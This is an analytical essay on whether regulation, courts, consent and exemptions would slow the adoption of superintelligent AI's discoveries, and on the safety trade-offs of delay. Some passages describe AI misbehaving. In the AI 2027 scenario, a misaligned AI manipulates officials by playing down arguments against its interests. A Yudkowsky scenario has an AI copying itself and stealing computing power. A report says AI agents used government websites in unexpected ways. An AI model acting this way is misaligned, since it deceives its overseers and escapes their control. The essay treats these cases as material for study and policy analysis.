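Hanson argues that regulators belong to a worldwide culture and follow the consensus of influential people. If something goes wrong, a regulator who did what everyone else was doing gets much less blame than one who did something unusual. He cites aircraft, where most countries copied American rules, and human cloning, where China did not go its own way, though many people had expected it to. He adds that only a few countries can pursue a new technology at first, so their early rules become the standard that others are afraid to depart from.

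A worldwide refusal is much more likely if countries copy each other's decisions. If 20 countries each had a 41 per cent chance of refusing a technology and decided independently, they would almost never all refuse it. If they instead all followed one leading country on half of all technologies, the chance of all 20 refusing would be about one in five.

Hanson probably overstates how uniform regulation is around the world. American farmers grow genetically modified crops that European farmers mostly can't, and China kept building reactors while Germany closed its last ones. He also wrote that governments everywhere had rejected challenge trials for COVID-19, but Britain began one a few months later. In most of the cases he lists, regulators had a lot to fear from a mistake and their governments had little to gain from regulating differently. With superintelligence, the gain could be far larger.

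Regulators can also copy each other's decisions to allow a technology. Hanson observes that policy varies much more over time than between countries. In early 2020, for example, health authorities in most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks within a few weeks. If the leading regulators came to trust AI simulations of drug trials, many others would probably follow within a few years, and a limit that had looked permanent could disappear almost everywhere.

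### Advisers who count the cost of delay

Some rules stay in place because the people in charge don't know the rules' downsides or fear blame if a change goes wrong. In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests that AI advisers could help with both problems.

His main example is the COVID-19 vaccine. President Trump wanted it before the 2020 election but couldn't follow every technical detail or put trusted experts in every office. An AI adviser could have explained how challenge trials might save months and then identified each obstacle, even a committee that went home for the weekend instead of deciding on Friday. If the public could consult the same adviser, politicians who followed its advice could cite it in their defense when things went badly, and would find it harder to justify ignoring it.

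The challenge trial example is weaker than Shulman suggests, because those trials wouldn't have supplied the safety data that the FDA also wanted. But the general point is sound. The news often covers people harmed by a drug but rarely those who die waiting for one. A trusted estimate of deaths from waiting would make it harder for an agency to treat delay as the safe choice.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some questions may be impossible to answer without an experiment, that many people ignore good advice, and that politics is about power as well as knowledge. Shulman replied that some people already forecast much better than others, so there is room to improve. He also said that a leader can act on good advice without convincing everybody, and that even 5 per cent of voters could swing elections if they took such advice seriously.

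His reply works for rules that survive because people don't know the harm they do, but the harm done by many rules is well known. Economists have written for decades about the harmful effects of housing restrictions, and a homeowner who opposes new flats may understand that the shortage makes their house more valuable. The judges in the Golden Rice case ruled mainly on monitoring and on the right to a healthy environment, so a better estimate of how many children the rice would save might not have changed their minds.

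Shulman also expects unlimited cheap AI lawyers to help builders get through the paperwork, but a project's opponents could use them too. If preparing an objection costs $50 instead of $50,000, a neighbour can object to every stage of a project, and the courts' backlog could grow. Cheap legal work would speed up building only if courts could also process cases faster, or if legislatures reduced the grounds for objecting.

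### Consent that rests on manipulation

AI that is good at explaining a rule's drawbacks could also be good at misleading people about them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model's claims were mostly accurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuasion on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025 and found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Both studies measured small shifts in opinion among volunteers, so they don't show how well AI could persuade a parliament or a town facing a real decision.

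In AI 2027, a superintelligence called Agent-5 has goals its makers didn't intend, but it is the best adviser American officials have ever had. It manipulates people by trading favours, giving them accurate information that interests them, and playing down arguments against its own interests. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials later allow factories to spread into areas where people live, and every step looks lawful.

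People can consent to a technology only if they have a fair chance of hearing what is wrong with it. If the AI seeking permission also controls what they learn, they don't have that chance, and getting their agreement is closer to evasion than to consent. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI. If the answer favours OpenAI, they have good reason to doubt it. He suggests that leaders could rely on systems that their own allies had built or checked. This would reduce the risk of one company's bias, though the checkers would still need some way to detect a bias that the AI was hiding.

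Shulman also worries about people who would rather not hear the truth. Many choose news that flatters their side, though few would pay for a service that admitted lying to them. Cheap AI could produce detailed, attractive propaganda for views that few experts now support. He thinks AI will probably still improve public understanding overall. Opponents of a technology could use propaganda as easily as its makers, so even heavy use of it might not overcome a refusal to accept the technology.

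Persuasion can also backfire. In 1998 the seed company Monsanto advertised heavily in Britain to win support for genetically modified food. A survey it had commissioned then found that public support was collapsing, and the results leaked to the press. The campaign didn't stop the fall, though it may not have caused it, since other food scares had already made people suspicious. People who learned that an AI had been steering their opinions might refuse the next technology out of anger, even if it was safe.

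Optimistic plans also rely on trusted advice. In the AI Futures Project's plan, it makes politicians willing to carry out ambitious reforms. Astral Codex Ten calls this the forecasters' "excuse" for assuming that governments would act. That description is fair, since nobody has yet seen an AI forecast lead a divided legislature to do something it disliked.

### Reforming the rules in advance

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for deliberate reform. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he listed "constraints from humans" among the things that would limit even a very capable AI. He gave nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts as examples of technologies that work well but have suffered from regulation or misplaced fear. He wrote that an AI with good values would not break laws or harm people to get round such constraints.

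He expects the constraints to weaken with time. At first they would limit AI heavily, but AI could then help improve the trial system, help create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, or improve the science so that drugs needed fewer human trials. He predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, even with about a year of trials for each drug, which is optimistic for the reasons Teslo gives.

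Amodei doesn't think it is right to coerce people who opt out. He expects most of them to change their minds, because movements against technology have usually had little effect on what individuals buy and use. He thinks the technologies that stall are those that depend on collective decisions, such as nuclear power. Golden Rice fits this view well, since it was stopped by a court and not by the families who had tried it. Vaccines fit less well, because millions of people have individually refused them.

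By June 2026 Amodei had more specific proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that agencies such as the FDA were set up for a slower pace of discovery, and that AI will "jam or overload" them unless they change. He assumes that a drug typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators expect most candidates to fail. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of a drug's toxicity, best dose and movement through the body, so that they can adopt these methods as soon as they work.

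One item on his list, the synthetic control arm, would let trials recruit far fewer patients. An ordinary trial compares n patients on the drug with n others who don't get it. If individual results have variance σ², the measured difference between the groups has variance 2σ²/n. If a model or old records could show exactly how untreated patients would have done, researchers would need only a treated group. With m patients in that group, the variance would be σ²/m, so m = n/2 would give the same precision, and a trial of 400 people could shrink to 100.

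That is the best case. The drug could look better than it is, because old records often describe patients who were sicker or had worse care, and a model may have unknown errors. A smaller trial would also miss more of the rare side effects. Setting the standard in advance, as Amodei suggests, would at least make regulators state the accuracy they require of a model before a company has money at stake.

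In the same essay, Amodei proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones, so he isn't asking for looser rules on AI itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its own lead. Faster approval of AI's discoveries would also raise demand for Anthropic's products. These interests are a reason to check his claims about trials carefully, but they don't make the proposals wrong. Most of the proposals resemble changes that people outside the AI industry want.

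### Those who lose can organise

Reform by consent has to deal with people who gain from the present rules. Suppose repealing a rule would bring $10 billion to a country of 300 million people and cost 20,000 licence holders $2 billion. The gain is about $33 per person, while each licence holder loses $100,000 on average. The licence holders will hire lobbyists and attend every hearing, while most other people won't know about the hearings.

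The winners could afford to compensate the losers, since a quarter of the gain would cover the whole loss with $500 million to spare. When ride-hailing apps reduced the value of taxi licences in New South Wales, the Australian state charged a levy of one dollar a trip to help compensate the owners. Japan gave the samurai bonds in a similar bargain, though the government imposed it. If superintelligence made a country several times richer, that country could offer far more generous terms than New South Wales or Japan did.

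Governments often fail to offer payments to people who would lose out if a rule were removed, and those people may not believe a promise of payments that a later government could stop. Doctors or drivers who expected AI to replace them entirely would also lose their bargaining power once the rule was gone, because nobody would need to keep paying them, so they might reasonably demand the money first.

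Compensation works only on people who object for financial reasons. MASIPAG's objections to modified rice include fears for the environment and for farmers' independence, and its members might see a payment as a bribe. Someone who thinks it wrong to alter wild mosquitoes won't change their mind just because the country has become richer. Such people may be outvoted or persuaded in time, but where the courts protect their right to object, even a few of them can delay a technology for years.

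## Which uses of new technology need no approval?

Most software and mathematics needs no approval, and an AI company can usually use its own models internally before any regulator has seen them. Armed forces largely review their own technology, and criminals don't seek approval. If regulators, courts and voters slowed the civilian uses of superintelligence, these groups could still adopt it quickly, and the public might see little change in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, argues that regulation could keep AI's economic effects small until a system is already dangerous.

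### Software and mathematical results

Software needs permission mainly when it does something that the law already regulates. For example, a program that looks for tumours in scans counts as a medical device and needs FDA clearance.

Governments have found it hard to restrict software itself. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad anyway in 1991, and the federal government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Supporters later printed the source code in books, which the rules let them export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

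A mathematical result can also do harm without anyone adopting it in the usual sense. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. An attacker can exploit a weakness in encryption as soon as they understand it, while every bank and ministry has to replace its own systems.

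### Inside the AI companies

An AI company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run internal versions that comply with any request. Staff may also let these versions read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which no customer's chatbot can do.

AI research is the most important internal use here. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code and that its model Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Writing code is only part of research, and both companies gain if investors believe such statements. Hashim and colleagues report that by December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's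 president, Greg Brockman, were writing about approaching superintelligence and calling for standards that would keep people in control.

Companies can also use their discoveries in-house. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres. When Google announced the agent in May 2025, it had been using this method for more than a year and saving about 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity. AlphaEvolve didn't become generally available to outside customers until July 2026. But a company can't give its staff an untested drug, and it still needs a factory to make a newly designed chip.

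Rules that apply only to release can widen the gap between the AI a company uses itself and the AI available to everyone else. Suppose the research output of a company's AI doubles every year and a regulator takes six months to approve each model. The company's own model is then about 1.4 times as productive as the one the public can use. If AI speeds up AI research until output doubles every two months, the same wait makes the company's model eight times as productive as the public one.

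### Which laws reach a model before release?

Several laws now cover internal use, but none of those below requires a company to get permission for it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Probably applies, unless the system serves only scientific research |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company assesses the risks and reports to the state |
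| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, amended in March 2026 | Much the same as California |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies promise auditors and safety teams |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Requires approval only before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test models before internal use |

The European law is the least clear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act could cover a company's own use of its AI, except for systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company might claim that exception for a model that did only AI research, but the claim would be much weaker if the model also wrote the company's marketing.

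California's law is more explicit. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that a company must publish its risk assessments and safeguards before using a frontier model extensively in-house, and must consider whether the model could get around its internal oversight. It must also send the state periodic reports on catastrophic risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the law never defines "extensively" and doesn't require anyone to check the reports independently. The reports are also quarterly, while staff may change an internal model every day. New York's amendment closely aligned its law with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

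These laws are mild partly because stricter ones failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that up to June 2026 the strictest state bills had made little progress, while those resembling what companies already did had become law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked instead for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including internally.

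The White House prefers making agreements with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised this approach when the White House announced its accord with the industry in September 2026, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

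The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Until something like it becomes law, an American AI company has more freedom in its early work than a drug company. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must send the FDA detailed plans before they test a drug on people.

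### What armed forces may skip

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. Armed forces have similar exemptions for other technologies. The US Navy runs dozens of nuclear reactors without licences from the civilian regulator. In the 1991 Gulf War, about 250,000 American troops took pyridostigmine, a pill meant to protect them from nerve gas. The FDA had not approved the pill for that purpose, but it let the Pentagon give it without the troops' consent. Congress later decided that only the president could waive consent in such cases.

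Militaries do review new weapons themselves. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified it but carries out legal reviews under its own rules. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 calls for senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These reviews can stop a weapon, but the reviewers work for the organisation that wants it and rarely publish their findings.

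Software that only advises people may not need the review required for autonomous weapons. Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is probably an example, since a person orders each strike. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon could hit them.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon started the wider Maven project in 2017. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract by $795 million because it expected many more users, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The system then had over 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, extrapolating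 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By March 2026 every regional US command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

That is quick for such a large organisation, though it took about nine years from the start of the project. The Pentagon was exempt from civilian law, but it still had to connect old systems that stored data in different formats, and it moved responsibility for Maven between offices several times.

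Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war in 2026, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at once and planners had presumably chosen some targets in advance. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less careful.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and people disagree about how much AI had to do with it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon is investigating itself and had not released its findings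 by 26 November, so outsiders can't yet settle the matter. A drug company, by contrast, must give a regulator its data before selling a drug.

### Those who ignore the law

A state can break the law on a much larger scale than an individual criminal can. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Individuals can usually use a technology illegally only once before someone notices. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had used a forged ethics certificate, announced the first gene-edited babies. He went to prison for three years, and China made the practice a specific crime.

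An AI system might also act without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no access to nonpublic data at the financial regulator (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). This behavior falls far short of a system pursuing its own aims, but approval rules would constrain such a system only if someone could enforce them against it.

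### Could regulation hide the danger?

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued online about what the world would look like shortly before superintelligence. Christiano expected economic growth to accelerate visibly first. Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing at around 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

Yudkowsky started from the difference between inventing something and being allowed to sell it. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would gain almost nothing. An AI might drive perfectly, but it couldn't put cars on the road unless officials agreed. Rich countries already knew they could grow faster by building more houses and admitting more workers, but they had forbidden both. He concluded that moderately clever AI would face the same barriers and have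 little effect on economic statistics.

Those barriers don't stop research inside an AI company. Yudkowsky therefore thought a laboratory could reach a dangerous system before earlier versions had changed much outside it. Such a system would go ahead "without FDA approval", and AI would have a large effect on the economy only once.

Christiano replied that regulation doesn't cover everything. AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He also argued that a slightly weaker AI would come before any world-changing one, and that people would invest heavily in it because it would already be very profitable. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which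 everyone would notice.

He was not certain of this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff, with little warning, about a one-in-three chance. He also conceded that a sudden jump would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

Yudkowsky's vaccine example is weaker than it looks, because the FDA's review was only a small part of the wait for the COVID-19 vaccines, and some of the testing would have been necessary even if everyone had agreed to hurry. His argument also holds only if nearly the whole economy is closed. In one version of the earlier model of restricted industries, AI could still double output with half of all tasks off limits, and people would notice if output doubled within ten years.

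### What has happened since 2021

Growth so far looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast. World output rose by a little over 3 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, about the usual rate, even though AI improved enormously. But this is only weak evidence against Christiano's forecast, because he expected growth to accelerate later, once AI was much more capable.

Investment looks closer to Christiano's forecast. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and expected the industry eventually to invest trillions. Yudkowsky said his view more or less ruled that out. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts those four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of that was for AI, and data centres aren't research, but spending on this scale is hard to reconcile with a world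 where regulation leaves AI little room for profit.

Programming is a good test because it is barely regulated. Christiano roughly guessed that income from AI coding tools would start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most $160 million by 2025. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like this one. In December 2025 Anthropic said that a single coding product had reached an income rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. That favours Yudkowsky on the size of the jump. It also shows that AI can publicly become very profitable before it is dangerous enough to end the world.

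People have also noticed the danger before growth has sped up. ARI's letter cites incidents with groups of AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts, and by December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected governments to respond badly even to an obvious crisis, and he may still be right, since none of those bills is law. Economic growth is still a poor warning signal if the most capable models are used inside the companies that built them. Reports on internal use, like those California requires, would give an earlier warning.

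### Materials, factories and helpers

Ignoring the law removes social limits but not physical ones. By the earlier estimates for new medicines, a dictator who ignored every rule would still wait about eight years for a drug that doctors had good reason to trust, or about three if AI did the laboratory work instantly. Weapons need less testing, but people still have to make them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and spent millions of dollars on a plant meant to produce tonnes of the nerve gas sarin. The plant never worked properly, and the cult made the gas for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway in a small, impure batch. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

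Superintelligent advice might have fixed the chemistry, but it would not have supplied the equipment. Secrecy also causes delays, because a group in hiding can't recruit openly or order whatever it likes. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI copies itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power and improves itself until it can build microscopic machines. Stealing computing power is plausible, since it needs only software. Getting from there to working machines is much less plausible, because someone or something has to handle real materials and find out which designs fail.

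Even the Pentagon depends on people who can refuse to work with it. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude was running inside Maven, refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, but a senior official admitted that the Pentagon couldn't easily switch to another model. One supplier's refusal therefore delays a buyer who has alternatives but doesn't stop it. An AI acting against everyone's interests would have fewer willing suppliers, if they knew what they were dealing with. For example, a laboratory that makes DNA to order can turn away a dangerous request only if it recognises the danger.

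## Would slower deployment of AI's discoveries make the world safer?

Slower deployment would make the world safer if people used the time to find out what could go wrong, and if the delay held back dangerous uses at least as much as protective ones. Existing rules often delay protective uses more, because a vaccine maker has to wait for approval that someone building a biological weapon won't seek. When the discoveries are medicines, delay also means that more people die. The case for slowing down the most powerful AI systems is stronger than the case for slowing down everything they discover, and getting good medicines to people sooner would make it easier to wait for superintelligence.

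### Time to learn about harms

Regulators, courts and old habits could keep most of a superintelligence's discoveries out of use for years. Without those limits, people would use each discovery as soon as they could build it. If a discovery had a hidden harm, the delay would give people a better chance of noticing it before everyone depended on the discovery.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models this idea. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some industries that have switched can switch back, but others have to keep it and suffer the damage.

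Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming. Suppose the chance of one is 20 per cent at first, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40. An industry should switch when

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × total future loss if unable to switch back

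Industries where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt the new technology first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and a disaster does damage of between one and five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the last industries should switch after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, they should wait almost 60 years. Faster progress means adoption should be slower in this example because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

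These long waits depend on the assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first, and in the 2.6 per cent case no industry should switch for about 18 years. If the new technology were twice as good from the start, then under the same formula about a quarter of industries would switch at once and the rest within about 23 years. When the possible damage is smaller than the output, adoption should be faster if progress is faster. The model also requires growth to stay below the interest rate, which is 4 per cent in the example, so it can't be applied directly to explosive growth.

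Another assumption is that people learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only in use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, using it is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If a period of full use would reveal the harm and people could then stop, it is worth trying at probabilities up to 40 per cent. But if they couldn't stop, they should adopt it everywhere at once only if the probability is below about 14 per cent.

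Both assumptions hold for some discoveries but not others. Trials can reveal a drug's common side effects before it goes on sale, but doctors found the blood clots from Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine only after millions of people had received it. A gene drive would also be harder to recall than a pill once it had spread through wild mosquitoes.

Delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime, as they do during a drug trial but not while a drug waits for a hospital to sign a contract. Early use also teaches little if nobody follows it up. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a count of the 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008, of which they had completed 26 five years later. The best use of the time is therefore usually to deploy in stages, starting in a few places and making someone responsible for monitoring them.

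### When the defence takes longer than the attack

Suppose AI designs a dangerous virus for an attacker and a vaccine for everyone else on the same day. If the attacker needs a month to make the virus and the defenders need 11 months for the vaccine, the time the first US COVID-19 vaccine took, the world is exposed for ten months.

AI could make such gaps much more frequent. The average number of threats without a defence is the rate at which threats appear multiplied by the length of the gap. If each gap lasts ten months, one new threat every five years would leave the world exposed a sixth of the time, while one a month would leave it facing an average of ten undefended threats at once. These rates are invented, and attacks would probably stay much rarer than designs because few people want to cause a pandemic and making a weapon is hard. Still, the time it takes to test a defence matters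 more as threats become more frequent.

Abolishing the rules wouldn't close the gap, because much of those 11 months went on trials that a sensible defender would have wanted anyway. It makes more sense to do the slow work beforehand, and regulators already allow some of this. Flu vaccine makers change the strains every year without repeating large trials. Since 2002 the FDA has also been able to approve some treatments for deadly agents on evidence that they work in animals, when testing this in people would be unethical. In 2003 it approved pyridostigmine this way, for use against one nerve agent.

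In 2002, Nick Bostrom named the general idea differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that the protection comes first. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His examples include air filters, early detection of infections, vaccines and more secure software. Buterin puts more weight on speeding up defences, partly because he fears what a government powerful enough to stop dangerous research might do.

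Both ideas depend on distinguishing defensive technologies from offensive ones, which is often difficult. Air filters are easy to classify because they protect against many diseases and are hard to misuse, but a general model of how viruses infect cells is much harder. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing the goal of a drug-design AI system from avoiding toxic molecules to finding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies with uncertain harms and finds that the best policy depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits.

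### A stock of unused discoveries

If the number of discoveries doubled every year and deployment was delayed by eight years, someone who skipped the wait could use 256 times as many discoveries as everyone else. A government or company that deployed many of them at once could surprise rivals who had no time to prepare.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned medicine can sit on a company's shelf with little risk that anyone will seize it and put it to another use. An unused AI model is riskier because thieves can copy it and other companies can build similar ones. Discoveries stored as designs would be just as easy to copy, although a thief would still have to make the drug or weapon. The danger is therefore greatest for software and for things a small workshop can produce.

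Unused advances can also build up during a pause in AI development. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that chips and algorithms might keep improving throughout the pause. AI could then advance very suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have had no experience of living with intermediate systems.

Ending a delay gradually would reduce the shock. In the eight-year example, removing the whole delay overnight would multiply the technology in use by 256. If governments instead shortened the delay steadily over 16 years, the technology in use would grow about 2.8-fold each year rather than doubling. That would still be extremely fast, but the backlog would be spread over the 16 years.

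A stock of unused discoveries also has a benefit, because people can choose the order in which to deploy them. A government with a thousand tested designs could start with the vaccines and air filters. But it would need to know what the stock contained, and AI companies might treat their unused discoveries as trade secrets.

### Who gets an exemption?

Strict rules make exemptions valuable. The FDA gives some companies a voucher that cuts the agency's target time for reviewing a drug from ten months to six, and companies may sell these vouchers. In 2015 the drug company AbbVie paid $350 million for one. If saving four months on one ordinary drug is worth that much, permission to skip years of delay on many AI-designed products could be worth far more.

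Powerful companies can also use permits against their rivals. For about four decades before 1991, large Indian firms needed a government licence to expand production. In 1967 an official report by the economist R. K. Hazari criticised Birla, one of the country's largest business groups, for collecting far more licences than it used, which helped keep competitors out.

A US executive order signed in June 2026 asked companies to let the government assess advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). By October, however, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was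 describing a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. If officials can decide case by case under unpublished rules, they can favour their friends, and a company that is refused can't easily show that the decision was unfair.

Bostrom notes that a pause on AI with an exception for national security could move the work from companies to the military, which is less transparent and puts more emphasis on destructive uses. He thinks this could also make it easier to use AI in a coup. If a similar exemption let the armed forces use AI's discoveries years before anyone else, the rest of society would lose some of its ability to resist the military.

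Removing all the limits would give the most power to the company with the best AI, because it would make the most discoveries and could use them immediately. A rule that everyone must follow, including the government and the leading company, would restrain whoever was strongest. Public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would also make favouritism harder.

Companies adopt a new technology too early when other people bear most of the damage, and the most harmful uses may be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose letting industries with low potential for public harm adopt freely while the others wait. A regulator would need only a rough idea of which industries are the most dangerous. But lobbying tends to reverse this order, since the companies with the most to gain from an exemption push hardest for one.

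### The cost of waiting

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths, delaying it would lead to deaths too. He argues that people alive today should therefore accept a surprisingly high risk from superintelligence.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

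(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

But people can also delay the launch until safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system.

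Bostrom's timing model probably overstates the harm of short pauses. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. But the world's population is fairly young, and 62 million deaths a year among roughly 8.2 billion people is about one in 130. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it succeeded, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die during it, provided it reduced the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would achieve, but that is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near the levels Bostrom considers.

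Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is only partly fair, since Bostrom recommends a pause in many cases. His calculations show why people might disagree about timing even if they agreed on the risk. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little to lose from haste, unlike a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait.

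Bostrom's calculation assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. If the new medicines took another ten years to reach people, the average lifespan after success would be about 1,100 years instead of 1,400, and the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 96 per cent. The approval process therefore hardly affects his case for building superintelligence. But it matters greatly to patients, because at the current rate about 620 million people would die during those ten years. Many of them could be saved, but only if the medicines were as good as he hopes.

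The harm from slowing down AI also depends on what limits how quickly discoveries reach patients. If each discovery takes a fixed time to reach them, one made a year later arrives a year later. But suppose 1,000 promising drugs are waiting and hospitals can test only 100 a year. If AI stopped finding new drugs for five years, hospitals would still test just as many, and patients would lose only the benefit of any better drugs that would have been tested ahead of those already waiting. A pause in AI development would then cause few deaths, while more testing capacity could save a great many lives.

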